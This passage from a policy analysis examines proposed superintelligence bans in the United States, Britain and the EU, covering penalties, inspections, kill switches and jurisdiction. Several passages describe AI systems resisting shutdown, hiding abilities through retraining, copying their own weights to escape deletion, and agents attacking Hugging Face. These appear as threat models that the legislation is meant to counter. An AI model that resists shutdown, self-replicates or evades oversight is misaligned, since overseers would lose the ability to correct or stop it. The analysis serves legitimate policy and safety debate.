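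The pause has no end date, and it would continue if the Senate refused to confirm a secretary or Congress provided no money. Sanders's data-centre bill from March is stricter still, because its Senate text keeps a moratorium in place until Congress passes another law. The pause in the September bill could end without a second law on AI safety, although the department would need funding every year.

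Congress has used a similar threat before. In 1984 it scheduled a series of bans on the land disposal of untreated hazardous waste, each to take effect unless the Environmental Protection Agency set treatment standards by a fixed date. This gave waste companies a reason to want the agency to finish, and it met the final deadline in May 1990. AI companies would have the same reason to want a working department.

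Presidents usually weaken a regulator they dislike by keeping it from doing its work. In February 2025, for example, the acting head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told its staff to stop nearly all work. Doing that to the AI department would prolong the pause, so a president who wanted faster AI would do better to fill the posts quickly with allies, issue weak rules and declare the pause over. A one-page rule could be clear and still approve any model whose developer signed a form. Congress could prevent this by putting minimum requirements, such as independent testing, in the law itself.

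"Fully staffed" is also a poor legal test, because large agencies always have vacancies. If the department had filled 950 of 1,000 posts, campaigners could sue to keep the pause going, and a company could argue that 600 were enough to end it. A short list of conditions would be easier to apply, for example a confirmed secretary, a minimum number of evaluators and a set of rules in force.

A long pause would also weaken itself as training became cheaper. After four years at Ho and colleagues' central estimate of 2.8-fold a year, the best model just below the line would match one that had needed the following amount when the pause began:

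10^25 × 2.8^4 ≈ 6 × 10^26 FLOP

That is about 60 times the bill's limit. Progress would probably be slower in practice, because nobody in the United States could legally try new methods on the largest models. But somebody would still need the power to lower the limit during the pause, and the natural department to do this might not exist yet.

### A president who favours superintelligence

The ban includes no comparable incentive. It depends on federal officials' willingness to bring cases. Trump has promised to encourage superintelligence, but he would presumably veto the bill, so the more likely danger is that a later president signs it and that president's successor declines to enforce it.

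TikTok shows how easily that could happen. In 2024 Congress passed a law to ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Three days later Trump told the attorney general not to enforce it, and extended that order several times. The app stayed available for the year or so before its owner completed a deal for the American business.

Courts would probably not force a president to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners wanted the FDA to stop states from using unapproved drugs for executions. The Supreme Court held that judges generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), it held that two states had no standing to sue over the federal government's failure to arrest more immigrants.

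A company that relied on a friendly president would still take a risk. Prosecutors usually have five years to bring federal charges, so a different administration could still charge a company in 2033 for breaking the ban in 2030. The outgoing president could pardon the executives, though a pardon might not stop a civil case to dissolve the company. Neither charges nor a civil case would help much if the company had already built a superintelligence that people couldn't control.

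The law could let state attorneys general ask a federal court to stop a prohibited project, as some federal consumer laws already do. The sponsors' summary mentions only the new department as an enforcer.

The government might also want superintelligence for itself. The ban applies to any "person or entity". The Supreme Court presumes that "person" in a federal statute does not include the government (*Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens*, 2000). "Entity" might be broad enough to cover the Pentagon, but Congress should name federal agencies expressly. ControlAI's British draft avoids this problem by binding the government.

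### Models already above the line

Dozens of existing models took more than 10^25 operations to train. The sponsors describe the pause as a halt to development, which suggests that companies could keep selling finished models until the department opened. The companies would then need charters, which Stan reports are required for selling advanced AI as well as building it.

The precursor ban could remove many of these models much sooner. It covers possession and deployment, so selling a model might be legal under the pause but still an offence under the ban if the model is good at hacking. The Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so prosecutors could not charge anyone for training such a model before the law existed, but they could charge a company that kept it afterwards.

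A company that had to delete a valuable model would probably demand compensation, and it might well lose. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that Kansas owed nothing to a brewer whose property lost most of its value when the state banned alcohol.

Congress would do better to set out what happens to existing models, and letting all of them stay on the market indefinitely would be a mistake. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let about 62,000 existing chemicals stay on the market, and most were sold for decades without safety testing. Congress was more careful with drugs. From 1962 it required the FDA to check whether the drugs it had already approved as safe also worked, and companies could keep selling them during the review. The agency judged about 1,000 of more than 3,000 products ineffective. The review took around two decades, which would be far too slow for AI,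 but the department could start with the most capable models and set a deadline for each.

The pause could also prevent safety fixes. If users found a way around a model's safeguards in the second month, and the developer could only fix it with more training, the fix would be illegal development under a strict reading of the pause. The bill should allow training that only makes an existing model safer, even though a developer might try to improve the model's abilities at the same time. Until the new department opened, another body such as CAISI would have to check for this.

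### Removing abilities and destroying systems

The department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting a shutdown command. A developer would test its model, retrain it to remove the ability and test it again. Government evaluators would then have to try to restore the ability through further training, because retraining can hide an ability without removing it. If they succeeded, the only options left would be to lock the model away or delete it.

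Federal regulators have ordered companies to delete AI models before. In a 2021 settlement, the FTC required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to destroy facial-recognition models it had built with customers' photos without proper consent. The company had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. That may be enough for a photo app, but the department would want to verify directly that a superintelligence had been deleted.

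It could never be completely certain. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up:

(4 × 10^11) × 2 = 8 × 10^11 bytes, or 800 gigabytes

That fits on a portable drive, and someone with a 10-gigabit connection could copy it in about 11 minutes. Inspectors could delete every copy in the company's records and still miss one. In 2014 government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room near Washington, decades after countries had agreed to keep the virus in only two laboratories. Removing every copy is hopeless for a model that its developer has released for download, such as Llama 3.1.

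The developer would also still have its code, its data and staff who knew how to build the model. The department would need to control the developer's chips as well, or it might have to destroy a rebuilt model a year later.

Destroying the model could also hinder a prosecution. In a drug case, officials can burn most of a shipment and keep a small sample for the trial. Nobody can keep a harmless sample of a superintelligence, and a defendant would want experts to examine the whole model to show that it did not meet the definition. But leaving it intact for two years of court proceedings would defeat the purpose of the law. Congress could require independent experts to test the model and record the results before officials destroy it, so that a jury would have evidence to consider.

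All of this assumes the system is still under control. A system able to disempower humanity might be able to copy itself elsewhere before officials arrived, so the power to destroy it is most useful after a worrying test result and before the system escapes.

### Prison and the "corporate death penalty"

The sponsors say that 20 years in prison is similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But under the main nuclear law, the Atomic Energy Act, anyone who knowingly takes part in developing an atomic weapon without authority faces at least 25 years and possibly life. The 20-year figure matches the penalty in section 832 of title 18 of the US Code for helping a foreign terrorist power with a programme to build nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction.

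Sanders and Casar's AI bill would be stricter than the Atomic Energy Act in one respect, because it would punish some people who acted recklessly as well as those who acted knowingly. The Act requires prosecutors to prove that a person acted knowingly. A developer might well misjudge what a new model can do, whereas someone is unlikely to build an atomic bomb unknowingly.

Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. Federal courts can already order a business to dissolve under the main law against organised crime.

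The penalty would be very hard to reverse. In 2002 a jury convicted Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, of obstructing justice. The firm stopped auditing public companies, and most of its 28,000 American employees had to find other work. Three years later the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction. A court could avoid repeating this by banning an AI company from training models during its appeal, and dissolving it only if the appeal failed.

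Dissolving a company could also spread its technology. A dissolved company normally sells its assets to pay its debts, and its most valuable asset might be a model just below the legal limit. Its researchers could immediately join a competitor. The department would need to take control of the models before the sale began.

The threat to close a company is hard to believe for a minor offence. No judge would want to close Google, with its email, maps and phone software, because one training run went 5% over the compute threshold. The sponsors' summaries list no smaller penalty for companies. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity, so fines and orders to stop work would probably be more useful to the department.

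As Ganglani (2026) pointed out in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an executive can't write off 20 years in prison as a cost of business the way a company can write off a fine. But he thinks that jailing researchers for building something nobody can yet define reflects fear and doesn't provide a framework for safety. That criticism is stronger for a researcher who misjudges a new model than for a chief executive who ignores an order to stop.

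### Support inside the companies and in Congress

Several current employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill. AP's report in the Los Angeles Times named Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who was speaking for himself. The statements AP quoted concern superintelligence, so they are better evidence of support for the ban than for the pause. A few endorsements can't show what most staff at these companies think.

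Progressives in Congress want to make the bill a priority for Democrats and for the party's potential 2028 presidential candidates, according to *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026). After the midterms, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause, a regulator and a permanent ban. Landes warned that some Democrats might not vote for a bill with 20-year prison terms. He also reported that local voters had passed about 33 measures restricting data centres, but those voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure, so the results are little evidence of what they think about superintelligence.

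The sponsors argue that the companies have already accepted the principle of a pause. In a September release, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office noted that Meta had promised to "stop development", and OpenAI to "halt further development", if they could not make their systems safe. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023 but dropped it in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety policy. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This change is the best evidence for the sponsors' view that only a law would bind the companies. But their claim that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps is overstated, because OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks that summer.

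Casar also argues that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck", and that no other industry decides for itself how much risk the public should bear. This argument supports compulsory regulation in general. The Commerce bills would also take that decision away from the companies, without imposing a pause or a permanent ban.

The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns on AI risks, seems to prefer something of that kind. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call in a statement that "a more measured approach is necessary". He did not propose a domestic alternative in the statement. Sanders's answer is that a driver heading for a cliff should brake, not just ease off the accelerator. That is a good reply if the danger is close. Axios noted that on the day Sanders announced the bill,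 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might be powerful enough to count as AGI. If the danger is ten years away, Congress has time to try licensing first.

### Weighing the danger against the benefits

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society gradually, over decades, much as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it by ordinary means. They warned that if this view is right, drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm, partly by concentrating AI in a few hands. OpenAI's controls failed for days during the July attack, which counts against their confidence in ordinary controls but doesn't show that superintelligence is near.

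When reporters raised the charge of alarmism, Sanders accepted the label and said it was better than being a parent or grandparent "asleep at the wheel", Common Dreams reported. He thinks it would be far worse to ignore a real danger than to act on one that turned out not to exist. Whether he is right depends on how much would be lost by acting.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank with funding from technology companies, argues that the bill would deprive people of large medical and economic benefits. Casar replies that the bill leaves most AI alone, which is fair for specialised systems such as AlphaFold. But general-purpose models increasingly help scientists to plan experiments and analyse results, and the pause would stop companies from improving the best of them.

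A rough calculation shows how much danger would justify that loss. If we count only the lives of people alive today, a delay breaks even when:

reduction in the risk of extinction = (lives lost per year of delay × years of delay) / people alive

About 60 million people die each year. If better AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a two-year pause would lead to 12 million preventable deaths. A tenth is a generous estimate, since new treatments take years to test. With 8 billion people alive, the pause would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.15 percentage points. On the same assumptions, a 50-year ban would lead to 300 million preventable deaths and would have to reduce the risk by almost 4 points.

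The real figures could be very different. The calculation ignores lost income, which would raise the level of risk needed to justify either policy, and future generations, which would lower it enormously. It also assumes that an American law would delay AI everywhere. But it suggests that someone who sees even a 1% chance of catastrophe could support a short pause that removed most of that risk and still oppose the permanent ban. Scholz, who thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome, would accept both, while a sceptic who puts the risk at zero would reject both.

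ITIF's medical argument is stronger than its economic one. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones found that fairly cautious people should accept only a small risk of extinction in return for faster growth, because extra income matters less to people who are already rich. He found that they should accept a much larger risk if AI would also help them live longer.

The permanent ban is therefore harder to defend than the pause, and it has no procedure for review. If researchers proved in 2040 that they could control a superintelligence, Congress would have to repeal the law before anyone could use one to cure diseases. The ban proposed in the Future of Life Institute's letter would instead end once scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public consented. Sanders and Casar could reply that a president who favoured superintelligence would soon find a panel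 of scientists who agreed with him. Congress could guard against that by requiring its own vote as well as the scientists' approval.

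## Inspection, emergency orders and penalties in Britain and the European Union

Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would also ban superintelligence indefinitely, but without creating a new department. It would give the home secretary, the minister responsible for policing and domestic security, powers to find banned projects, stop them and destroy what they had produced. ControlAI's draft sets out these powers in much more detail than the American sponsors' summaries.

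The draft dates from May 2026 or earlier. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* says that Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, helped to write it. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported that the group published the bill on 7 September, the day before Sobel introduced it. The wording had changed at least slightly by then, since Pinsent Masons quotes a definition that refers to a system's "capability", where the draft has "capabilities". Section numbers and other details may have changed too.

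| Power in the draft | Condition for using it | Time limit | Maximum penalty for ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chip users | The home secretary has designated the supplier | None | Civil penalty; two years in prison for deliberately hiding information |
| Report of suspicion | A supplier knows or suspects that a customer is committing an offence | None | Civil penalty |
| Challenge inspection | The company already has duties under the law, or officials reasonably suspect an offence | None | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |
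| Preservation notice | The material may be relevant to an investigation or to other work under the law | Set in the notice, with no maximum | The same |
| Suspension notice | An actual or likely breach, and a material risk of contributing to superintelligence | Set in the notice, with no maximum | The same |
| Emergency direction | A listed skill is near a level that threatens national security | Six months, renewable | The same |
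| Forfeiture and destruction | A court has convicted someone | Permanent | A court order, so contempt of court |

### From the chip register to the inspection

The home secretary would start by designating the main suppliers of AI computing power in Britain. Each supplier would keep a register of its customers, recording how much computing power each one gets and, as far as the supplier knows, what it is for. Suppliers would also send the government regular returns showing their total capacity and the share that goes to each large customer.

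A developer could stay out of the returns by renting chips from several suppliers. Suppose the reporting threshold is 10% of a supplier's capacity and five suppliers have 20,000 chips each. A developer could rent 1,900 chips from each, or 9,500 in total, without appearing in any of the returns. Officials can ask to see the full registers, but to find the developer they would have to combine all five and notice if several customers with different names were the same company.

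Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report a customer it suspected of using its chips to commit an offence. British banks have a similar duty for money laundering and file more than 850,000 reports a year. Chip suppliers would probably report too little, because they can see that a customer is using 5,000 chips day and night but usually can't see what the model is learning. The home secretary would have to publish guidance on warning signs. Unlike the banking rules, the draft doesn't forbid suppliers from tipping off a customer they have reported, so a cloud company could warn a developer before inspectors arrived.

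The inspectors would carry out what the draft calls a challenge inspection, a term from the Chemical Weapons Convention. They could enter business premises at a reasonable time without a warrant, copy records and demand explanations. A company that refused to let them in would commit an offence, but the inspectors couldn't force their way in. The police would have to get an ordinary search warrant to do that.

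Inspectors could also require a developer to let them, or outside experts they bring in, test its model. They could forbid the developer to watch or record the tests, or to keep the questions and detailed results. Otherwise the developer could train its next model to pass the same tests.

This secrecy would be hard to guarantee, because the model would normally run on the developer's own servers, which can record whatever anyone types. Inspectors would have to check that the developer had switched off its logs. They might do better to copy the weights and test the model on a government computer. The draft lets inspectors copy any data they find, which seems to include weights, but the government would then have to guard another copy of a dangerous model.

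Secret tests would also be hard to use in a prosecution. The defence would ask to see them. An English judge can let prosecutors withhold sensitive material, but if that would make the trial unfair, prosecutors have to disclose it or drop the case. The tests would therefore be more useful for deciding whether to halt a project than for convicting anyone. A company whose model failed might also not find out what to fix, because the home secretary could disclose only general conclusions.

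### Stopping the work and destroying the weights

If an inspection raised concerns, the home secretary could send the company a suspension notice ordering it to stop an activity or stop using particular chips. A preservation notice could meanwhile forbid the company to delete anything.

An emergency direction could apply even to a company that had done nothing wrong. Suppose a developer follows every precaution, but its coding model still becomes good enough at hacking to threaten the electricity grid. The home secretary could restrict the model for up to six months and renew the direction any number of times after reviewing the evidence and giving Parliament written reasons, but Parliament would not have to vote.

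Oddly, the draft gives companies less protection against a suspension notice than against an emergency direction. An emergency direction must set out the evidence, and the home secretary must consider whether a milder measure would be enough. A suspension notice only has to state its grounds, and it can last for any period the home secretary chooses. A minister who wanted to avoid explaining a renewal to Parliament could claim that a breach was likely and suspend the work for three years.

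The draft provides no appeal against either order. A company could ask the High Court for judicial review, but judges mostly decide whether a minister acted lawfully and rationally, and rarely question a technical judgement. Companies that the competition authority fines for running a cartel can appeal to a specialist tribunal, which looks at the merits of the case. The draft could include a similar appeal and keep the order in force until the tribunal decides.

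Destruction would become compulsory only after a conviction. The court would have to order the forfeiture of everything relevant to the offence, including weights, partly trained models, data, code, research records, chips and all backups. It would then have to order the destruction of everything forfeited, except what investigators needed. A complex criminal case can take years to reach a verdict, so the suspension and preservation notices would have to stay in force until then.

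The rule makes little sense for hardware, because a chip that trained an illegal model is an ordinary chip once erased. If a convicted developer had rented 10,000 chips worth $30,000 each, the court might have to destroy $300 million of equipment belonging to a cloud company that had done nothing wrong. The draft lacks the safeguard in the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, which requires a court to let anyone who claims to own the property argue against forfeiture.

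### Switching off a data centre

Destroying weights works only if officials find every copy. The same problem limits Sobel's kill-switch amendment, which would let a minister shut down British data centres in an emergency. The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones has proposed a similar last-resort power in the House of Lords, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that the Lords amendments would let the minister switch off AI systems as well as data centres.

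A shutdown order would work best against training. The largest runs need tens of thousands of chips, and nobody can move that many to another building overnight. Running a finished model takes far fewer. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the weights of an 800-gigabyte model takes:

800 / 80 = 10 chips

The model also needs some working memory, but two standard servers with eight chips each would be enough. If a thief, or the system itself, had already copied the weights, a minister could shut every large data centre in Britain and still miss a copy running in a rented office or in another country.

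The order would still limit what the system could do. Two servers can't run a thousand busy agents or train a more capable successor, so a shutdown could give people time to repair the damage and look for other copies. An order would also work well against a system that ran only on its developer's machines. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers, and switching those off would have stopped them, though a British minister would have had no power over computers in the United States.

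Sobel wrote in the PoliticsHome article *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that the power is "not without its limits". He expects a superintelligence to resist shutdown and copy itself, so he also wants a ban on building one.

Shutting down a data centre could do serious harm, because the same building may also process payments or store hospital records. The Lords' option of switching off one AI system is safer, but the operator would need to know in advance which machines run it. Ministers could require operators to keep that information and to practise cutting off a single customer.

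The Cabinet Office rejected the amendment. According to Mondaq, it told BBC News that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off", and that blocking access would not prevent people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere. That is true, but it is only a reason not to rely on a kill switch alone. A minister facing an attack run from a British data centre would still need the legal power to stop it the same day.

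An order comes too late for a model that anyone can download, so the only dependable time to act is before the developer publishes the weights. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, a House of Commons committee heard that some models cannot reliably be recalled after people have copied them widely.

### Self-reporting and whistleblowers

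A developer that tests its models carefully may discover that it has accidentally broken the law. Under the draft, a court deciding whether the developer was reckless would consider any test results the developer had failed to act on, so a manager worried about liability might prefer not to run the test.

To counter this, the draft requires the home secretary to create a self-reporting scheme. It would protect companies that report an accidental result if they can show that they took prescribed precautions. It would also reduce the liability of anyone who helps expose another person's offence before coming under investigation themselves. Competition authorities make similar offers to members of cartels, who know that another member may confess first.

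Whistleblowers would get an anonymous channel to a law enforcement body and the protections of existing employment law, and retaliating against them would become a crime. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) records that MPs heard in October from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. The committee learned that contracts and financial pressure can discourage staff from speaking up. British law already voids contract terms that forbid protected disclosures, but employees who could lose valuable shares may still stay silent.

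The immunity for whistleblowers is probably narrower than the drafters intended. It covers prosecution "under this Part", meaning Part 4 of the draft, but the offences of developing and deploying superintelligence are in Part 2. The immunity might protect an engineer charged with helping the company commit its offence, because the rule on helping is in Part 4. It would not cover an engineer charged directly under section 7, who could face a life sentence.

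Both schemes could also start too late. The law would take effect three months after it passed, but the home secretary would have six months to set them up. For up to three months, a company or employee who reported an accident could be confessing to a serious crime with no promise of protection.

### The fine for one developer

A person convicted of developing, deploying or operating superintelligence, or of pursuing automated AI research, could go to prison for life. Judges would have to consider how senior the person was, what they did to reduce the risk and whether they cooperated. A company would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover in the previous business year, whichever is greater. The Online Safety Act 2023 uses almost the same formula.

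OpenAI makes a useful example. Its annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, as Sherwood News (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*. If we use $20 billion as its turnover for that year, the largest fine for an offence in 2026 would be:

10% × $20 billion = $2 billion

If the offence continued, the court could add up to 5% of average daily turnover for each further day:

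5% × ($20 billion / 365) ≈ $2.7 million a day

The real maximum would probably be lower, because annualised revenue projects a recent month over a whole year and OpenAI was growing quickly. But in September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put the company's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. After a full year at that level, the maximum would be $7 billion, plus about $9.6 million a day. Because the draft uses the previous year's turnover, the maximum is smaller relative to current revenue for companies growing this fast.

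A cap based on turnover is even more lenient on a company with nothing to sell. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without releasing a product. If it operated in Britain and had no turnover, its maximum fine would be £18 million, less than 1% of the money it had raised. The drafters could fix this by basing the maximum fine on spending or assets when those are larger than turnover.

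A company that ignored the prescribed precautions would face a separate fine, which the home secretary would set. The draft mistakenly attaches this fine to section 13(7), which covers the minister's duty to review the rules, instead of section 13(9), which contains the offence. Parliament would need to correct the reference before anyone could rely on the fine.

### Researchers in London, computers abroad

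The draft's offences cover only conduct in the United Kingdom. Section 38 treats work as taking place there if a substantial part of its "technical, computational, operational or organisational steps" is carried out there.

Suppose a company's researchers in London design a new model, write the training code and start the run on computers in Texas. The computation happens abroad, but designing the model and writing the code are technical steps. Because the draft says "or", those steps should be enough if they are a substantial part of the whole. This case is plausible because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and most of Google's data centres are outside Britain.

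If the design work moved to California and London kept a few people to check results, a court might not consider the London work substantial. If all the work took place abroad, the company would commit no offence, even if it sold the finished model in Britain.

The rule would also apply if researchers in California trained a model in a British data centre, because the computation would take place in Britain. Executives who directed the training from California would count as acting in Britain too.

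The London company would be harder to catch than to convict. Because its computers are in Texas, its suppliers would not appear in the British registers and would have no duty to report suspicions. Officials would depend on a whistleblower or on the precautions that apply to developers. Inspectors could go to the London office and demand access to the model from there, but an employee in Texas could cut the connection.

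A British court could fine the company and seize its British assets, but American courts generally don't enforce another country's criminal penalties, so the weights in Texas would probably survive. An executive who stayed in the United States would also be safe from extradition for now, because it requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries. The law would still put pressure on developers that wanted to keep staff in London, though some would move them.

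### Who should enforce the law

The home secretary would hold all these powers and could delegate enforcement to a public authority while remaining responsible for it. The Home Office is a reasonable choice for raids and prosecutions because it oversees the police and MI5, but it has much less experience of judging what an AI model can do. The arrangement would also give one politician a lot of power, because the home secretary would write the list of forbidden skills, decide who seemed to be breaking the rules and order them to stop.

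In a December 2025 LabourList article, Sobel suggested making the AI Security Institute the regulator because of its technical expertise. The institute's budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

But the institute has no legal right to see a model before release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that its access depends on companies' cooperation, which doesn't guarantee that they will disclose incidents or act when the institute disagrees with them. However, a developer may be more open with scientists who can't punish it. If any test could lead to a life sentence, the developer's lawyers would tell staff to hand over only what the law required. Taylor's *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) described the institute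 as already in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew.

The committee therefore wants a separate regulator. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, the institute would supply evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. It could pause dangerous training and testing, block a release, suspend a service and require independent checks of a company's safety claims. Britain separates similar jobs in aviation. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why an aircraft crashed but doesn't assign blame, and the Civil Aviation Authority enforces the rules.

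Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, made a broader proposal in September for a single AI regulator to set policy and enforce the rules across the whole supply chain (LBC, *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI, committee warns*). A single regulator would give the public one place to complain and leave fewer gaps between existing watchdogs. But it would mostly deal with issues like privacy and unfair automated decisions, and could easily neglect a rare danger that only a few companies could cause.

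Sobel has backed three different enforcers in less than a year. The proposals are compatible, since the home secretary could delegate to a new regulator, but the bill would be stronger if it named one. The business committee's plan looks best for routine supervision. The home secretary could keep the power to give emergency directions, since these may depend on secret intelligence and need to come from someone who answers to Parliament.

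### The government's narrower plan

The government refused to support the bill on the day Sobel introduced it. It said a ban was not the "right approach", but that it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). It kept that position after MPs and peers urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt the ban (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The bill was due for its second reading, the first full debate on its principles, on 13 November, but was unlikely to get much further without government support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

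Ministers have been slow to say what the narrower measures are. In late 2025, a peer asked what powers the government was considering over superintelligent AI, and Lloyd (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that AI "is already regulated in the UK". In October 2026, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found that the government was still struggling to agree on how far new rules should go and which risks they should address.

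Burnham's warnings have since moved closer to Sobel's. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and read out part of a letter from the AI Security Institute. The institute said that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development, according to the transcript Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham wants people to be able to tell when AI is going wrong and "step in".

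He did not announce a legal power to do so. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) asks companies to be transparent and offers them the institute's help with testing. Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and the budget added £500 million for testing frontier models and for cyber defence.

The government intends to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill without the kill switch. The bill would bring data centres under cyber security rules and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. This should help victims of an AI attack respond, but it would do little to control the developer whose model carried it out. Burnham could still add a narrow power to the bill, such as a right for the institute to test a model before release.

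### What the European Union can already do

The European Commission has had such powers since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. The Act's duties for models with systemic risk, such as testing and incident reporting, began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's sale, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company has a right to respond first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

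The EU's AI Act doesn't mention superintelligence. The most detailed rules on loss of control are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can sign to show that they are complying with the Act. Every signatory must assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code also lists possible causes of loss of control, such as deception, self-replication and AI that improves other AI.

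A signatory to the code has to set levels of risk in advance, test the model against them and send the AI Office a report when it releases the model. It should not go ahead if the risk is unacceptable. Outside evaluators usually have to take part. If a model copies its own weights out of the company's control, the developer has five days to report it. Each company sets its own risk levels, so the AI Office has to judge whether they are strict enough. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, although it still has to obey the Act.

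| | British draft | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Not passed; the government opposes it | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| Enforcer | Home secretary or a delegated authority | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Power over unreleased research | Can suspend it | Doubtful if the company never puts the model on the EU market |
| Power over a finished model | Suspension, then destruction after a conviction | Restriction, withdrawal or recall from the EU market |
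| Maximum company fine | 10% of turnover or £18 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| The same fine on $20 billion of turnover | $2 billion | $600 million |
| Prison | Up to life | None |

The EU's biggest weakness against superintelligence is that the Act mainly regulates models that companies offer in Europe. The research models in the July attack were still in testing, so the Commission might have had no power over them. A developer could also respond to a recall by leaving the European market and continuing to train the model elsewhere. Leaving would cost it a lot of money, which gives the AI Office real influence over a company that sells its models widely, but much less over one that plans to keep its best system to itself.

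The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or recalled a model in the first four months, but that is too short a time to judge it by. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened its first formal case, against X, in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. The best score on FrontierMath's hardest problems could rise from 5% to nearly 100% in about 14 months, so the AI Office would have to use its power to restrict a model long before it finished a case about a fine.

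## Enforcing limits across borders

A developer that leaves the European market can continue training elsewhere, and a country that bans superintelligence can't stop developers in other countries from pursuing it. If American companies stop, Chinese ones might continue and take the lead. The Los Angeles Times linked the Sanders-Casar bill's long odds partly to competition with China, and ITIF (2026) argued that the bill would sacrifice American competitiveness.

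### How much time one country's ban might buy

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Scores from September suggest that the United States is still ahead. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many tests into one index, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the top score of 58. The three leading models that anyone could download were all Chinese. Xiaomi put its own MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 46.3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026), and the next two scored 45 and 44. The 12-point gap is hard to convert into months because the index moves unevenly. The top score was 53 earlier in September.

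If the leading country stops and the other one doesn't, the second catches up after:

months to catch up = lead in months / follower's speed

A speed of 1 means the pace at which the leader was advancing. Starting seven months behind, Chinese developers would catch up in seven months at that speed and in 14 months at half that speed.

Chinese developers might well slow down once they had caught up with American models, because they would have nobody ahead to copy. Some of their progress has come from training on the answers of American models, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of doing this with Claude. Building superintelligence could take years longer than catching up with today's models, or might not happen at all. A ban by one country would therefore delay superintelligence by some months, and nobody knows how long the world would have after that.

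### Whether the winner would be safe

In an article for RUSI, Browne answers the China objection by arguing that no state gains from a technology that nobody can control. He wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states to ban it everywhere.

His argument supports a treaty better than a ban by one country. A Chinese system that escaped human control would endanger Americans even if their own companies had stopped building such systems years before.

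A rough calculation shows what each side has to assume. Let a world in which both countries stop count as 0. Suppose that winning a race to a controllable superintelligence is worth 1 to a government, losing the race costs 1, and an uncontrollable system costs 10 whoever builds it. If q is the government's chance of winning and p is the chance that the system escapes control, racing is better than a treaty only when:

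(1 − p)(2q − 1) > 10p

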